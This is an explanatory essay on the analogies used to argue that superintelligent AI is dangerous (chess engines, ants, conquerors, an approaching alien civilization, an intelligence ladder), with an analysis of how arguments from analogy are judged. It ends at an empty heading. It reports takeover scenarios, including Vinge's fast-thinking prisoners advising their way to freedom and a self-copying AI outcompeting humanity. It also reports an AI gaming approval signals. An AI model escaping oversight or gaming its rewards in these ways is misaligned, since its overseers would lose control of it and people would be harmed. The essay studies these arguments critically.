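# Analogies for superior intelligence: chess engines, humans versus ants, and invading civilizations

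## What are these analogies, and what is each meant to show?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. People who warn about it have no example to study, so they often explain the danger by comparison. One comparison is with a chess engine, which people can expect to win even though they can't predict its moves. Another is with humans, who build over anthills without hating ants. A third is with the few hundred Spaniards who, with local allies, brought down the Aztec and Inca empires. Other writers ask how humanity would prepare if an alien civilization announced it was coming, or they draw intelligence as a ladder that has Einstein barely a rung above the village idiot and extends far above both.

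These analogies make different points, though speakers and writers often use several in a row, which makes them easy to mistake for one argument. The chess analogy is about who would win a conflict. The anthill analogy is about why something that bears people no ill will might still harm them. The ladder analogy is about how much room there is above the human level, not about conflict.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of superintelligence, dated to 1997 by the forum LessWrong, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. Stockfish, a free chess program that beats every human player, does not meet this definition because it can only play chess. A superintelligence also need not be all-knowing or all-powerful. Arbital, an online encyclopedia of ideas about AI safety, gives the example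 of estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. A superintelligence might be unable to work out the exact number, but no human could say that its estimate was probably 10% too low, because it would already have accounted for whatever reason the human had.

An argument from analogy uses a familiar case, called the source case, to draw a conclusion about another, called the target case. Here the source case is something like the chess game or the anthill, and the target case is humans facing superhuman AI. The reasoning is that the two cases share certain features, so something true of the source case is probably true of the target case as well.

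Many of the comparisons are also intuition pumps, a term the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett uses for thought experiments meant to bring out an intuitive judgement. He coined it in 1980 while criticizing John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment against the idea that computers understand anything. A reader who hears about ants in the path of a dam judges at once that the engineer has no grudge against them and that they will drown anyway. Whether that judgement carries over to AI depends on what the dam and the AI have in common. Supporters use the term too. A favourable *Book Review* on the forum site GreaterWrong describes the comparisons in a recent book on AI risk as "intuition pumps and historical parallels".

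### A short history

The idea of a machine far more intelligent than people is older than most of these analogies. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

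That proviso now reads like a warning, but Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, was mostly an optimist. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He didn't compare it to humans among ants or to an invading civilization. His closest remark was about the later machines, which other machines would design: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

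Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, introduced the comparison with animals in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He quoted Good's passage and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. About the months after its arrival, he wrote "I have only analogies to point to", and he chose the rise of humankind. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, whereas people run "what if" trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that ran such trials at much higher speeds to open a similarly large gap between themselves and people.

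Vinge also distinguished two ways in which a mind could be superior. The first, which he called "weak superhumanity", is faster thinking. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoners do. He had little doubt that, over years of their own time, the prisoners would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. The second, "strong superhumanity", is a mind that differs from the human one in more than speed. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight.

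Even some enthusiasts did not take the comparison with animals for granted. In September 1998 Vinge joined Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) in debating his paper on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to transcend human limits through technology. Hal Finney's first message, "Are posthumans understandable?", discussed what he called the "attractive analogy" between a posthuman's relation to a human and a human's relation to lesser creatures.

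Eliezer Yudkowsky, who took part in that debate and co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave several of the comparisons their present form. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the whole range from village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. He added that people who think intelligence is no match for a gun talk as if guns had grown on trees. Both remarks come from a draft of *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter published in 2008 in a book on global catastrophes.

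The same year, he used the ladder in an essay, *My Childhood Role Model*. He had already shown it at a conference in 2006, where the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged "way off on the right". In the essay just before it, *That Alien Message*, humanity is instead the superior party, a civilization with thousands of Einsteins who think for decades about very little evidence.

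The chess analogy followed in October 2008, in Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence*. He wrote that he could not guess what move Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, would make against a lesser grandmaster, yet he could predict that Kasparov would win, because he knew Kasparov was trying to win and trusted him to be strong enough to do it. Writers on AI later used the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure which actions a more capable agent will take while being confident of the result.

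Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought this way of arguing to a much wider public. Its preface compares humanity's future position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves, and a later chapter redraws the ladder. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, writing in *The Independent* with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, imagined a superior alien civilization sending word that it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that humanity would surely not just reply that it will leave the lights on, but that this was more or less what was happening with AI.

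Hawking made his best-known comparison the following year, in written answers to Reddit users that Tegmark (2015) reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A computer science teacher had asked how to talk to students about "evil AI", and Hawking replied that the real risk was competence, not malice. In his example, someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, but if there is an anthill in the region to be flooded, "too bad for the ants".

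The conquerors are the most recent of the five analogies to be developed fully into an argument about AI. In a 2020 forum post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, discussed Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean as precedents for a takeover by a small but more capable party. It was unclear from the start how much of their success came from cunning and how much from disease. Another forum post, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, lists its author's guesses on both points before doing the reading, including 90% confidence that Cortés had known much more than the Aztec leaders about earlier meetings between Europeans and Indigenous Americans.

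Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gathered much of this material in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers published in September 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book replaces Kasparov with Stockfish and the ants with orangutans. Most people wish orangutans well but destroy their forests anyway because they want the land. Yudkowsky and Soares place the chess comparison within a wider distinction between "hard calls" and "easy calls", which Adler explains with an ice cube in a review of the book. Nobody can track each molecule of an ice cube in a cup of water (a hard call), but anybody can predict that the cube will melt (an easy call).

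The comparisons have since reached readers well outside AI research. Huntington (2026), a physician who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the journal *Family Medicine*, picked out its "storytelling, analogies and fables". The publisher's page for the book promotes it with praise for the two writers' "brilliant gift for analogy, metaphor and parable".

### Three separate claims

Behind the comparisons stand three claims about superhuman AI, and a person can accept any one of them while doubting the others.

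The capability claim is that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. The motive claim is that a superintelligence would harm people, out of hostility or indifference. The headroom claim is that minds far more capable than any human are possible.

Hawking made all three claims in his Reddit answers. He said that a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at accomplishing its goals, which is close to the capability claim. He used the anthill to illustrate the motive claim. For the headroom claim, he suggested that an intelligence explosion might end in machines whose intelligence exceeds ours "by more than ours exceeds that of snails".

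Keeping capability and motive apart matters because skill at reaching goals does not determine what the goals are. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the companion site to the 2025 book, gives a reason. Two minds that start with the same information will tend towards the same predictions as they get better at predicting, since there is only one reality to check the predictions against. Nothing comparable pulls them towards the same goals, just as two excellent drivers can agree about which road is flooded and still drive to different towns.

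In the table, "yes" means that a comparison is relevant to a claim. It doesn't indicate how strongly the comparison supports the claim.

| Comparison | Capability claim | Motive claim | Headroom claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine against human | Yes: the stronger side wins by moves that nobody foresaw | No: the rules of chess supply the goal | Only within chess |
| People and ants | Little: no contest takes place | Yes: people do harm without hostility | No: the wide gap is a starting assumption |
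| Conquerors and empires | Yes: a small force overcomes a much larger society | In part: the conquerors had human aims, such as gold and land | No: both sides were human |
| Approaching alien civilization | In part: the visitors have technology that people lack | In part: nobody knows what the visitors want | No: the visitors' superiority is a starting assumption |
| Ladder of intelligence | No: a position on a scale is not a victory | No | Yes: the scale continues past the best humans |

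A person can agree that Stockfish would beat them without taking any view on whether a superintelligence would want to harm anyone. The anthill analogy illustrates indifference, but because the ants never notice the danger, it doesn't show how a machine would defeat armies and governments that had noticed it.

### What else a case for catastrophe needs

A case for catastrophe needs all three claims to be true. If the headroom claim is false, no machine gets far enough ahead to matter. If the capability claim is false, people could stop a machine that threatened them. If the motive claim is false, a machine that could overpower humanity would have no reason to do so and no plans that hurt people along the way. Suppose someone gives the headroom claim an 80% chance of being true, the capability claim 80% if the headroom claim is true, and the motive claim 80% if both of those are true. They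 should then give all three together about a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and any further premise that isn't certain lowers that figure.

AI Frontiers reports that Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which an AI no smarter than a "moderately genius human" already outcompetes humanity, because it can copy itself almost instantly, coordinate its copies, think faster and work without rest. This is close to Vinge's weak superhumanity. This AI's advantage is speed and numbers, so this version of the argument doesn't require showing that a mind can be as far above Einstein as Einstein is above a mouse.

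The further premises concern how AI systems come to have goals and what follows from having them. Yudkowsky listed his premises and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which ones he denied, and Caplan (2016) published the list with his replies. It begins with the orthogonality thesis, the view that a highly intelligent system can pursue almost any goal, so intelligence does not make it kind. Next comes instrumental convergence, the view that very different goals call for the same means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Yudkowsky's example was a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, which could use the atoms in human bodies even though it hates no one. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the rest of the first item too full of jargon to judge.

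Other premises are about how AI is built today. Developers start with billions of random numbers, called weights, and an automated process adjusts them a little at a time until the model's outputs improve, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers grow these systems without understanding them. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reports that they compare developers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

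They also hold that training rewards outward behaviour and may leave a system with inner drives that nobody chose. They compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked the taste of sugar because sugar provided energy, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides no energy. Similarly, an AI whose training rewarded signs of human approval might, with more power, find a way to produce those signs without the approval. The last premise in this group is that future systems will have goals, though only in the sense that Stockfish behaves as if it wanted to win when it defends its pieces and lays traps.

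None of these premises is about the size of a gap in intelligence, so neither the chess game nor the anthill can supply them. The book's thesis explicitly depends on how a superintelligence is built. Its prediction, as quoted in *AI Ethics*, a page from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, covers any group that builds one "using anything remotely like current techniques". It would not cover a superintelligence whose makers understood its goals and had chosen them deliberately, even if that system were as capable in the world as Stockfish is at chess.

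## How can an argument from analogy be tested?

In an argument from analogy, the source case has features P and a further feature Q, and the target case has P, so the target probably has Q or something close to it. The premises can be true and the conclusion false, so what matters is how much the premises support the conclusion, and this varies widely. An engineer can predict the stresses in a planned structure by building a model out of water pipes, because equations of the same form describe both. Other arguments from analogy give their conclusions no support.

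A well-known argument by the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid is nearer the weak end. In 1785 Reid noted that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun, receive its light and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that they had inhabitants too. The philosopher Paul Bartha uses this argument as a test case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), and sets it out in the kind of table that the philosopher of science Mary Hesse introduced in 1966.

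| | Earth (source case) | Mars (target case) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| | has a moon | has moons |
| | turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
| | subject to gravity | subject to gravity |
| Inferred similarity | supports life | may support life |

In Hesse's terms, horizontal relations run across the table. They are similarities and differences between the two cases, such as both planets having moons. Vertical relations run down a column and connect the features of a single case, usually as cause and effect. Reid's list doesn't show whether having a moon helps a planet to support life, which is a question about a vertical relation.

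Hesse called the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy, terms she took from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source case that the target case may or may not share. Because nobody has a superintelligence to examine, every conclusion about superintelligence is now part of the neutral analogy, as life on Mars was in Reid's day.

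### Why counting similarities is not enough

An argument from analogy seems better when the two things have more similarities. In the nineteenth century John Stuart Mill turned this idea into a rough calculation: if two things share nine out of ten known properties, there is a 0.9 probability that the second has any further property of the first. He applied it only where people already knew a good deal about both things, as when botanists find a new species of plant. He dismissed Reid's argument because it didn't meet this condition. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found the argument "not unplausible" because Reid had claimed so little.

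One problem with Mill's calculation is that nobody knows how to count properties. The fact that Earth and Mars both orbit the sun could count as one similarity, or as three if we separately count that their orbits are nearly circular and run in the same direction. The properties people list are also nothing like a random sample because, as Bartha points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an advocate of an analogy will highlight similarities and a critic will play up differences.

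A worse problem is that some similarities have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein compared the relation "has the same colour as" among swans with "has the same length as" among line segments. In both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this similarity is no reason to conclude that line segments of the same length do too.

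The psychologist Dedre Gentner offered a more careful way of measuring similarity. In her structure-mapping theory, two cases are analogous if the same pattern of relations connects their parts, whether or not the parts look alike (Gentner 2025, *Analogy*). An electric circuit can therefore resemble a plumbing system, although wires look nothing like pipes (Gentner and Smith 2012, *Analogical Reasoning*). Gentner also proposed that a feature is more likely to carry over from one case to the other if it belongs to a system of connected relations than if it stands alone. This partly explains what is wrong with Reid's list, whose items mostly stand alone.

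But a close match in structure can also mislead, because a real similarity can make Q less likely even when it is part of an elaborate pattern. Biologists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which makes it somewhat more plausible that simple life exists on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago than it is today, which made it a better place for life but less like Antarctica. Gentner's principle therefore gives the argument for life on ancient Mars less support than the argument for life there now. Antarctica and present-day Mars are both cold, but this similarity counts against the conclusion, because the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of the cold.

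### What connects the features

Hesse's own answer was that the vertical relations should be causal. Norton (2011), in *Analogy*, quotes her asking whether the presence of people on Earth gives any reason to expect people on the Moon. The argument is strong if the features the two bodies share help to explain why there are people on Earth, and weak or worthless if the features in which the Moon differs tend to prevent people from living there. The Moon is round, rocky and about as far from the sun as Earth, but it has no air to breathe.

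Requiring a known cause is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" he studied in the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. Metal points attracted the fluid, so he suggested that they would attract lightning too. He couldn't say how any of the twelve features caused this attraction, but he was right to take the idea seriously and to call for an experiment to test it.

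Bartha replaces Hesse's condition with two broader requirements. The first, prior association, is a clear connection in the source case between the shared features and the further feature Q. The connection can be causal, a mathematical proof, or a strong statistical link. The second, potential for generalization, is some reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target case. The argument fails if there is a critical disanalogy, meaning a known difference that would break the connection.

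A line of British court cases shows how much can depend on a single difference. In 1932 the House of Lords considered the case of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The judges held that the manufacturer had a duty to take reasonable care, because it could foresee the harm and the customer couldn't examine the drink first. A later court extended this principle to engineers whose careless repairs had caused a lift to fall. But the principle did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. Although a crane is as much like a bottle of ginger beer as a lift is, the workman lost because the reason for the original ruling didn't apply to him.

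Reid's argument partly meets the first of Bartha's requirements, though most of the similarities he lists don't help. Nearly all life on Earth depends on energy from sunlight, so it is relevant that other planets receive sunlight too. Turning on an axis may matter a little, since it spreads the warmth. Having a moon has no obvious connection with life.

The argument fails the second requirement, but this became clear only when astronomers learned more about the planets. Reid did not know that Mercury has almost no atmosphere or that the surface of Venus is hot enough to melt lead. Every similarity he listed in 1785 still holds, but his conclusion is now far less plausible for most of the planets he had in mind.

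An analogy for superintelligence can go unrefuted for a long time simply because nobody knows enough about superintelligence to find where the comparison fails, and this doesn't count as support for the analogy. Bartha concedes a version of this worry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he writes that his model may be too vague or too permissive. He also concludes only that an analogy that passes makes an idea worth investigating, and he attaches no particular probability to the idea.

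In the 1980s Todd Davies and Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who later co-wrote the 2014 article with Hawking, proposed making arguments from analogy logically valid by adding what they called a determination rule, which specifies the attributes that together fix the outcome. Suppose that a used car's year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history together fix its value to a given buyer. Then two cars that match on all of these points must have the same value to that buyer, and anyone who knows the first car's value can deduce the second's. Such a rule is hard to establish. Medical researchers test drugs on animals without knowing every attribute that affects the outcome, and the factors that would decide a conflict between people and a superintelligence are at least as uncertain.

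### Norton's facts in place of rules

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks the search for general rules is a mistake. No law of nature ensures that things alike in some ways will be alike in others, and Norton's chapter describes many analogies in the history of science that failed. Dark patches on the Moon looked like seas, and lines on Mars looked like canals. Light travels in waves, as sound does, so physicists wrongly concluded that it must also need a medium. Asking for a causal connection would not have caught these errors. Water does have a causal connection with seas and canals, but there was no water in the patches or the lines.

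Norton thinks a good analogical inference is justified by a particular fact that covers both cases, which he calls the "fact of analogy". His example is Galileo, who in 1610 watched the line between light and dark move across the Moon. Bright points appeared in the darkness ahead of the line, then grew and merged with it. Galileo knew that mountain peaks on Earth catch the sun before the plains do, and inferred that the Moon had mountains. He used the distance between the points and the line to calculate that the highest mountains rose about four miles.

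Galileo's argument hardly depends on the Earth. He needed to know that straight rays of sunlight were casting shadows on an uneven surface, and he could then calculate the heights with geometry. Norton remarks that a person turning their head in a lantern-lit room would have served just as well as the Earth, since the light reaches the tip of the nose before the rest of the face.

Engineers still use another of Norton's examples, the Reynolds analogy. A hot gas flowing through a cool tube loses momentum to the walls through friction, and it also loses heat to them. The analogy treats the two losses as results of the same process, which gives the equation f/8 = St. The friction factor f measures the loss of momentum, and the Stanton number St measures the rate of heat transfer. Friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer, so the equation saves a lot of work where it holds. Engineers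 found out where it holds by measuring, rather than by judging how similar momentum and heat are. It is a rough approximation for gases in turbulent flow, and it fails for liquids and for smooth flow.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that there is no universal rule but thinks that Norton's account covers only some cases. Often the person making the argument can't start from the fact of analogy, because that is what they are trying to establish. This seems right, especially for superintelligence, since anyone who already knew what governs a conflict between people and a far more capable machine would not need an analogy with chess. Easwaran, in a review of Bartha's 2010 book *By Parallel Reasoning*, similarly says that people tend to use analogies in fields they don't yet understand well enough for stronger arguments.

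The dispute makes less practical difference than it may seem to. Bartha asks what connects the features in the source case and whether anything would break that connection in the target case. Norton tells people to investigate the target case. Both would have someone worried about AI look for evidence about how AI systems work instead of listing resemblances.

### Illustrating, showing what is possible, and raising a probability

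How demanding these tests should be depends on what the analogy is for. Some analogies only illustrate a claim. A teacher who compares electric current to water in a pipe isn't offering the water as evidence about electricity, and the comparison succeeds if the students understand the lesson. Hawking's anthill can likewise illustrate what harm without malice would look like.

Other analogies show that something is possible. If someone says that a small force can never bring down a large empire, a single conquest refutes them, provided it really happened as described. The conquest need not resemble AI in any other way. But the conclusion is weak, because it doesn't show whether such an event is likely or extremely rare.

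The most ambitious use of an analogy is to make a claim more probable. The tests for shared causes and critical disanalogies all apply to this use. Charles Darwin argued carefully from the breeding of farm animals to natural selection. He wrote in a letter that the analogy, together with what people knew of the struggle for existence, made his hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree". He then relied on how well the hypothesis explained many other facts.

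Probability theory gives a reason for similar caution. In the standard account, evidence E supports a hypothesis H, given background knowledge K, when

P(H | E and K) > P(H | K),

which means that H is more probable with the evidence than without it. It's often unclear what E is supposed to be in an argument from analogy. Someone who has known for years that chess programs beat people learns no new fact when a speaker mentions it in a talk about AI. At most they notice a connection that they had missed. They may be right to change their mind, but the connection has to justify the change, and the chess result alone can't.

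People switch between these uses of an analogy without saying so. A speaker may worry an audience with a vivid story, then tell critics that it was only an illustration. Critics make the opposite mistake when they list every way people differ from ants, as if the comparison were meant as a proof.

### Yudkowsky's warnings about analogy

Yudkowsky himself is one of the harshest critics of reasoning by analogy. In his June 2008 essay *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, he argued, according to a summary by MinibearRex (2012), that studying one thing usually doesn't help you understand another unless the two are especially similar "on a deep level". He returned to the subject that November in *Failure By Analogy* (2008), a month after he had introduced the comparison with Kasparov.

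He was criticizing the claim that artificial neural networks would become intelligent because they resembled the brain. He asked why nobody compared them to an earthworm's brain, which also has neurons. He gave other examples of the same error, including an alchemist who coats lead with lemon glazing because lemons and gold are both yellow. He proposed testing such predictions by asking how surprised a person would have a right to be if they failed. Astronomers would have a right to be astonished if Mercury turned up in the orbit of Mars tomorrow, because a theory they have confirmed in great detail rules it out. Someone who expects house prices to keep rising because they have risen for twenty years would have no right to be astonished if they stopped.

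Yudkowsky's second test is to explain the target case without mentioning the source case. The Wright brothers could have told someone who had never seen a bird that their aircraft would fly because its wings push air downwards, which produces lift. Yudkowsky accepted that analogy works for simple things, such as crossing a river on a log because a log worked last time. He thought it much less reliable for complex things, where one internal difference can outweigh any number of external similarities.

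The economist Robin Hanson, who had also taken part in the 1998 debate about Vinge's paper, replied the next day in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008). He objected to the contrast between surface and depth, arguing that every comparison leaves out some details and keeps others, and that whether it keeps the right ones depends on its purpose. A hammer and a mask may have a similar texture and balance of colours. This resemblance is trivial to someone working out what it would cost to carry the hammer around, but important to someone choosing decorations for a wall. Hanson thought people could learn something about the arrival of machine minds from the arrival of farming and industry, because economists had useful ways of comparing them.

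Hanson has the stronger argument on this point, since relevance to the conclusion also decided the ginger beer cases. But his reply doesn't refute Yudkowsky's second test. A person who thinks economic growth is the right basis for comparison should still be able to explain why it would govern the arrival of machine minds.

Neural networks have since become the basis of the most capable AI systems, and readers disagree about how this reflects on the 2008 essays. Some think Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that neural networks would fail without a proper theory of intelligence. Others read him as saying only that a resemblance to the brain was a bad reason for confidence. On either reading, the episode is a useful caution for people who reject analogies, because showing that an argument is bad doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Analogies can also be a good source of ideas to test. The Wrights,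 for example, learned something about steering from watching birds twist their wings.

The science writer Adam Becker made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's later work. Reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for *The Atlantic* in 2025, he objected that the book relied on weak analogies where it needed scientific evidence. Readers of Yudkowsky's stories have long had the same general worry. In a forum discussion of an animated version of *That Alien Message*, one commenter contrasted people who keep correcting their model of the world with people who carry "a little bag of stories" and act on whichever one fits best.

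The complaint is fair to only some parts of the book. The book's account of how developers train AI systems describes the systems directly, so a critic has to address it as a description. The inference from that account to what such systems will want relies much more on the comparison with evolution and sweeteners. By Yudkowsky's own standard, that inference should still seem sound without the comparison.

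### Do metaphors change people's minds?

A bad analogy can do harm because comparisons can affect what people believe. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Metaphors We Think With* (Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, 2011), in which people read a short report about rising crime in a fictional city and then recommended what the city should do. One version called crime a beast preying on the city, and the other called it a virus infecting the city. People who read about a beast were more likely to recommend tougher policing and punishment, while people who read about a virus were more inclined to look for causes and propose social reforms. Very few thought the metaphor had influenced them. Most credited the crime statistics, which were the same in both versions.

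Gerard Steen and colleagues (2014) repeated the study, adding a version of the report with no metaphor. In two of their four experiments, they asked for people's preferences both before and after the reading. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people keener on enforcement whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about crime had shifted since the first study, so researchers needed to remeasure which policies people associated with each metaphor. When they did this, they again found an effect.

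An effect that appears or disappears with such changes is probably not large. These experiments also changed only a word or two in a report about a familiar problem. A long comparison between AI and an invading army might have more or less influence on someone who has never thought about AI, and the crime studies don't show which. They do give a reason to distrust the feeling of having been persuaded by the facts alone, since participants in the first study had that feeling too.

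### Five questions for each comparison

The theories of Hesse, Gentner, Bartha and Norton differ in many ways, but together with Yudkowsky's warnings they suggest five questions to ask about analogies such as those to chess engines, ants and conquerors.

1. Which claim does the comparison concern, and is it there to illustrate that claim, to show that something is possible or to make it more probable? A story that explains indifference well hasn't failed because it says nothing about who would win a war.

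2. What brought about the outcome in the source case? If historians can't agree on how far disease explains the fall of the Aztec empire, it is hard to say which lesson the conquest holds.

3. Is there evidence, apart from the comparison, that the same cause would be at work between people and a superintelligence? A person should be able to give it without mentioning chess or ants, as the Wrights could explain their aeroplane without mentioning birds.

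4. Does any disanalogy remove that cause or reverse its effect? People design and train AI systems, for example, whereas ants had no part in making people. A difference like this matters only if it changes what produces the outcome.

5. Would other source cases, chosen just as fairly, point the same way? Somebody who picks one successful conquest should also look at the expeditions that failed.

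## How can you know a chess engine will win without knowing its moves?

Supporters use the chess comparison to make the capability claim more plausible. The comparison depends on predicting the winner without predicting the moves, which is unusual. Suppose a beginner plays Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match. The argument has five steps.

1. If the beginner could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, they could play those moves themselves and be as strong as Deep Blue.
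2. They are much weaker than Deep Blue, so they can't predict all of its moves.
3. They do know what the moves are for, which is to win the game.
4. They have good reason to think that Deep Blue is better than they are at finding moves that win.
5. So they should expect to lose, even though they can't say how.

Steps 1 and 2 are known as Vinge's principle. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's recollection of running into the problem when he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write this story. The principle applies to a person working unaided. A beginner with a copy of the program on their phone can predict every move by running it.

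Steps 3 to 5 describe Vingean uncertainty. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* gives the everyday example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict a single turn, but can predict before getting into the car that they will reach the airport. To predict this, the visitor must believe that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough to manage it and knows the city. The last condition is easy to overlook because it depends on the city as well as the driver. With an excellent driver who doesn't know the city, the visitor might still miss the flight.

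### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital uses an imaginary second player, RandomBlue, to answer the possible objection that anyone sure of the result must know more about the moves than they admit. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, the beginner writes down a probability for every legal move. If there are 20 legal moves and the beginner has no idea which is best, they can give each one 5%. RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to these probabilities.

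The beginner has the same expectations about the next move whichever opponent they face, but they should expect very different results. Suppose that on every turn they assign a total probability of 10% to moves that are serious mistakes, because they can't tell these from good moves. Over 40 turns, RandomBlue has more than a 98% chance (1 − 0.9⁴⁰) of making at least one serious mistake, while Deep Blue will make very few.

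Suppose next that the opponent gives up its queen, a move the beginner had rated at 1%. If the opponent is RandomBlue, this is good news, because the lottery has landed on a move that the beginner was right to think poor. If the opponent is Deep Blue, it is bad news. Deep Blue estimates a probability of winning, EU, for each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. If it plays the queen sacrifice z, then

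EU[z] > EU[y] for every other legal move y,

including the sensible move the beginner expected. The sacrifice is therefore probably better than anything the beginner had considered.

You can't infer anything from a surprising move unless you know how the player chooses moves. Yudkowsky used a forerunner of RandomBlue in a 2008 essay, *Expected Creative Surprises*, and a commenter on the essay pointed out that an opponent who moves completely at random is also surprising. Each surprise from that opponent should make the other player more confident of winning.

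Another commenter objected that RandomBlue, the randomized player, would never make a dreadful move, since people give no probability to moves that a champion would never play. That would be true if the person assigning the probabilities could recognize every dreadful move. If Kasparov assigned them, RandomBlue would be very strong, and if he had solved chess, it would play perfectly. The gap between Deep Blue and RandomBlue is therefore larger when the person making the predictions knows less about chess.

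Critics have also replied that many mindless processes have unpredictable steps but a predictable result. One reader gave the example of coin tosses in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later forum discussion of the essay. Earlier readers had suggested a thermostat and a pinball, which always ends up in the hole.

RandomBlue shows how the coins differ from chess. From the probability of heads on each toss, you can calculate that 1,000 fair tosses will probably give between 469 and 531 heads. You can't predict the result of the game from the beginner's probabilities for each move alone, because they leave out that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win.

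The thermostat is a much closer match. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. So this kind of prediction requires the system to have a goal and enough power to reach it, but not much intelligence. The thermostat will fail, for example, if the boiler is too small for the weather.

### Knowing the rules but not their consequences

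The rules of chess fit on a page or two, and in principle they settle whether White can force a win. A logically omniscient person, who knows every consequence of their beliefs, would know the answer from the rules alone. *Belief and Incompleteness*, from the research institute SRI, illustrates how unrealistic logical omniscience is with a conversation between two imaginary chess programs. Each assumes that anyone who knows the rules must also know who wins, so they agree there is no reason to play.

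No real player, human or machine, can follow every possible game to its end. A logically omniscient beginner with Deep Blue's program could calculate each of its moves and wouldn't need Vingean uncertainty. An ordinary beginner learns something about chess whenever Deep Blue moves. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a surprising move by a stronger player as a new fact about the unknown consequences of known rules. RandomBlue's moves contain no such information, because they come from the beginner's own guesses.

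### Putting a number on the gap

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. The formula for a player's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)),

where d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. Two players with equal ratings have a d of 0 and an expected score of 0.5 each.

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, a forum post, gives Stockfish a rating of 3700 and the human record, held by Magnus Carlsen, as 2882. The 818-point difference gives the human an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(818/400)), which is about 1/112, or 0.9%. Carlsen at his best would therefore expect to score one point in 112 games, almost certainly from two draws, according to the post.

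This calculation is crude, mainly because engines get their ratings by playing other engines, while people get theirs by playing other people. The two groups have played few serious games against each other, so nobody can be sure that a point on one scale equals a point on the other. The developers of KataGo, a leading Go program, warn that their networks' ratings may be slightly inflated because the networks play only each other. If the true gap between Stockfish and Carlsen were 600 points, Carlsen's expected score would be about 3%, and if it were 1,000 points, about 0.3%. He would lose a match in either case, but his chance of drawing or winning a single game would be about ten times higher with the smaller gap.

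The formula also treats strength as a single number, so it can't represent an opponent who is weak in general but knows how to beat one particular player.

### Is it the skill or the track record?

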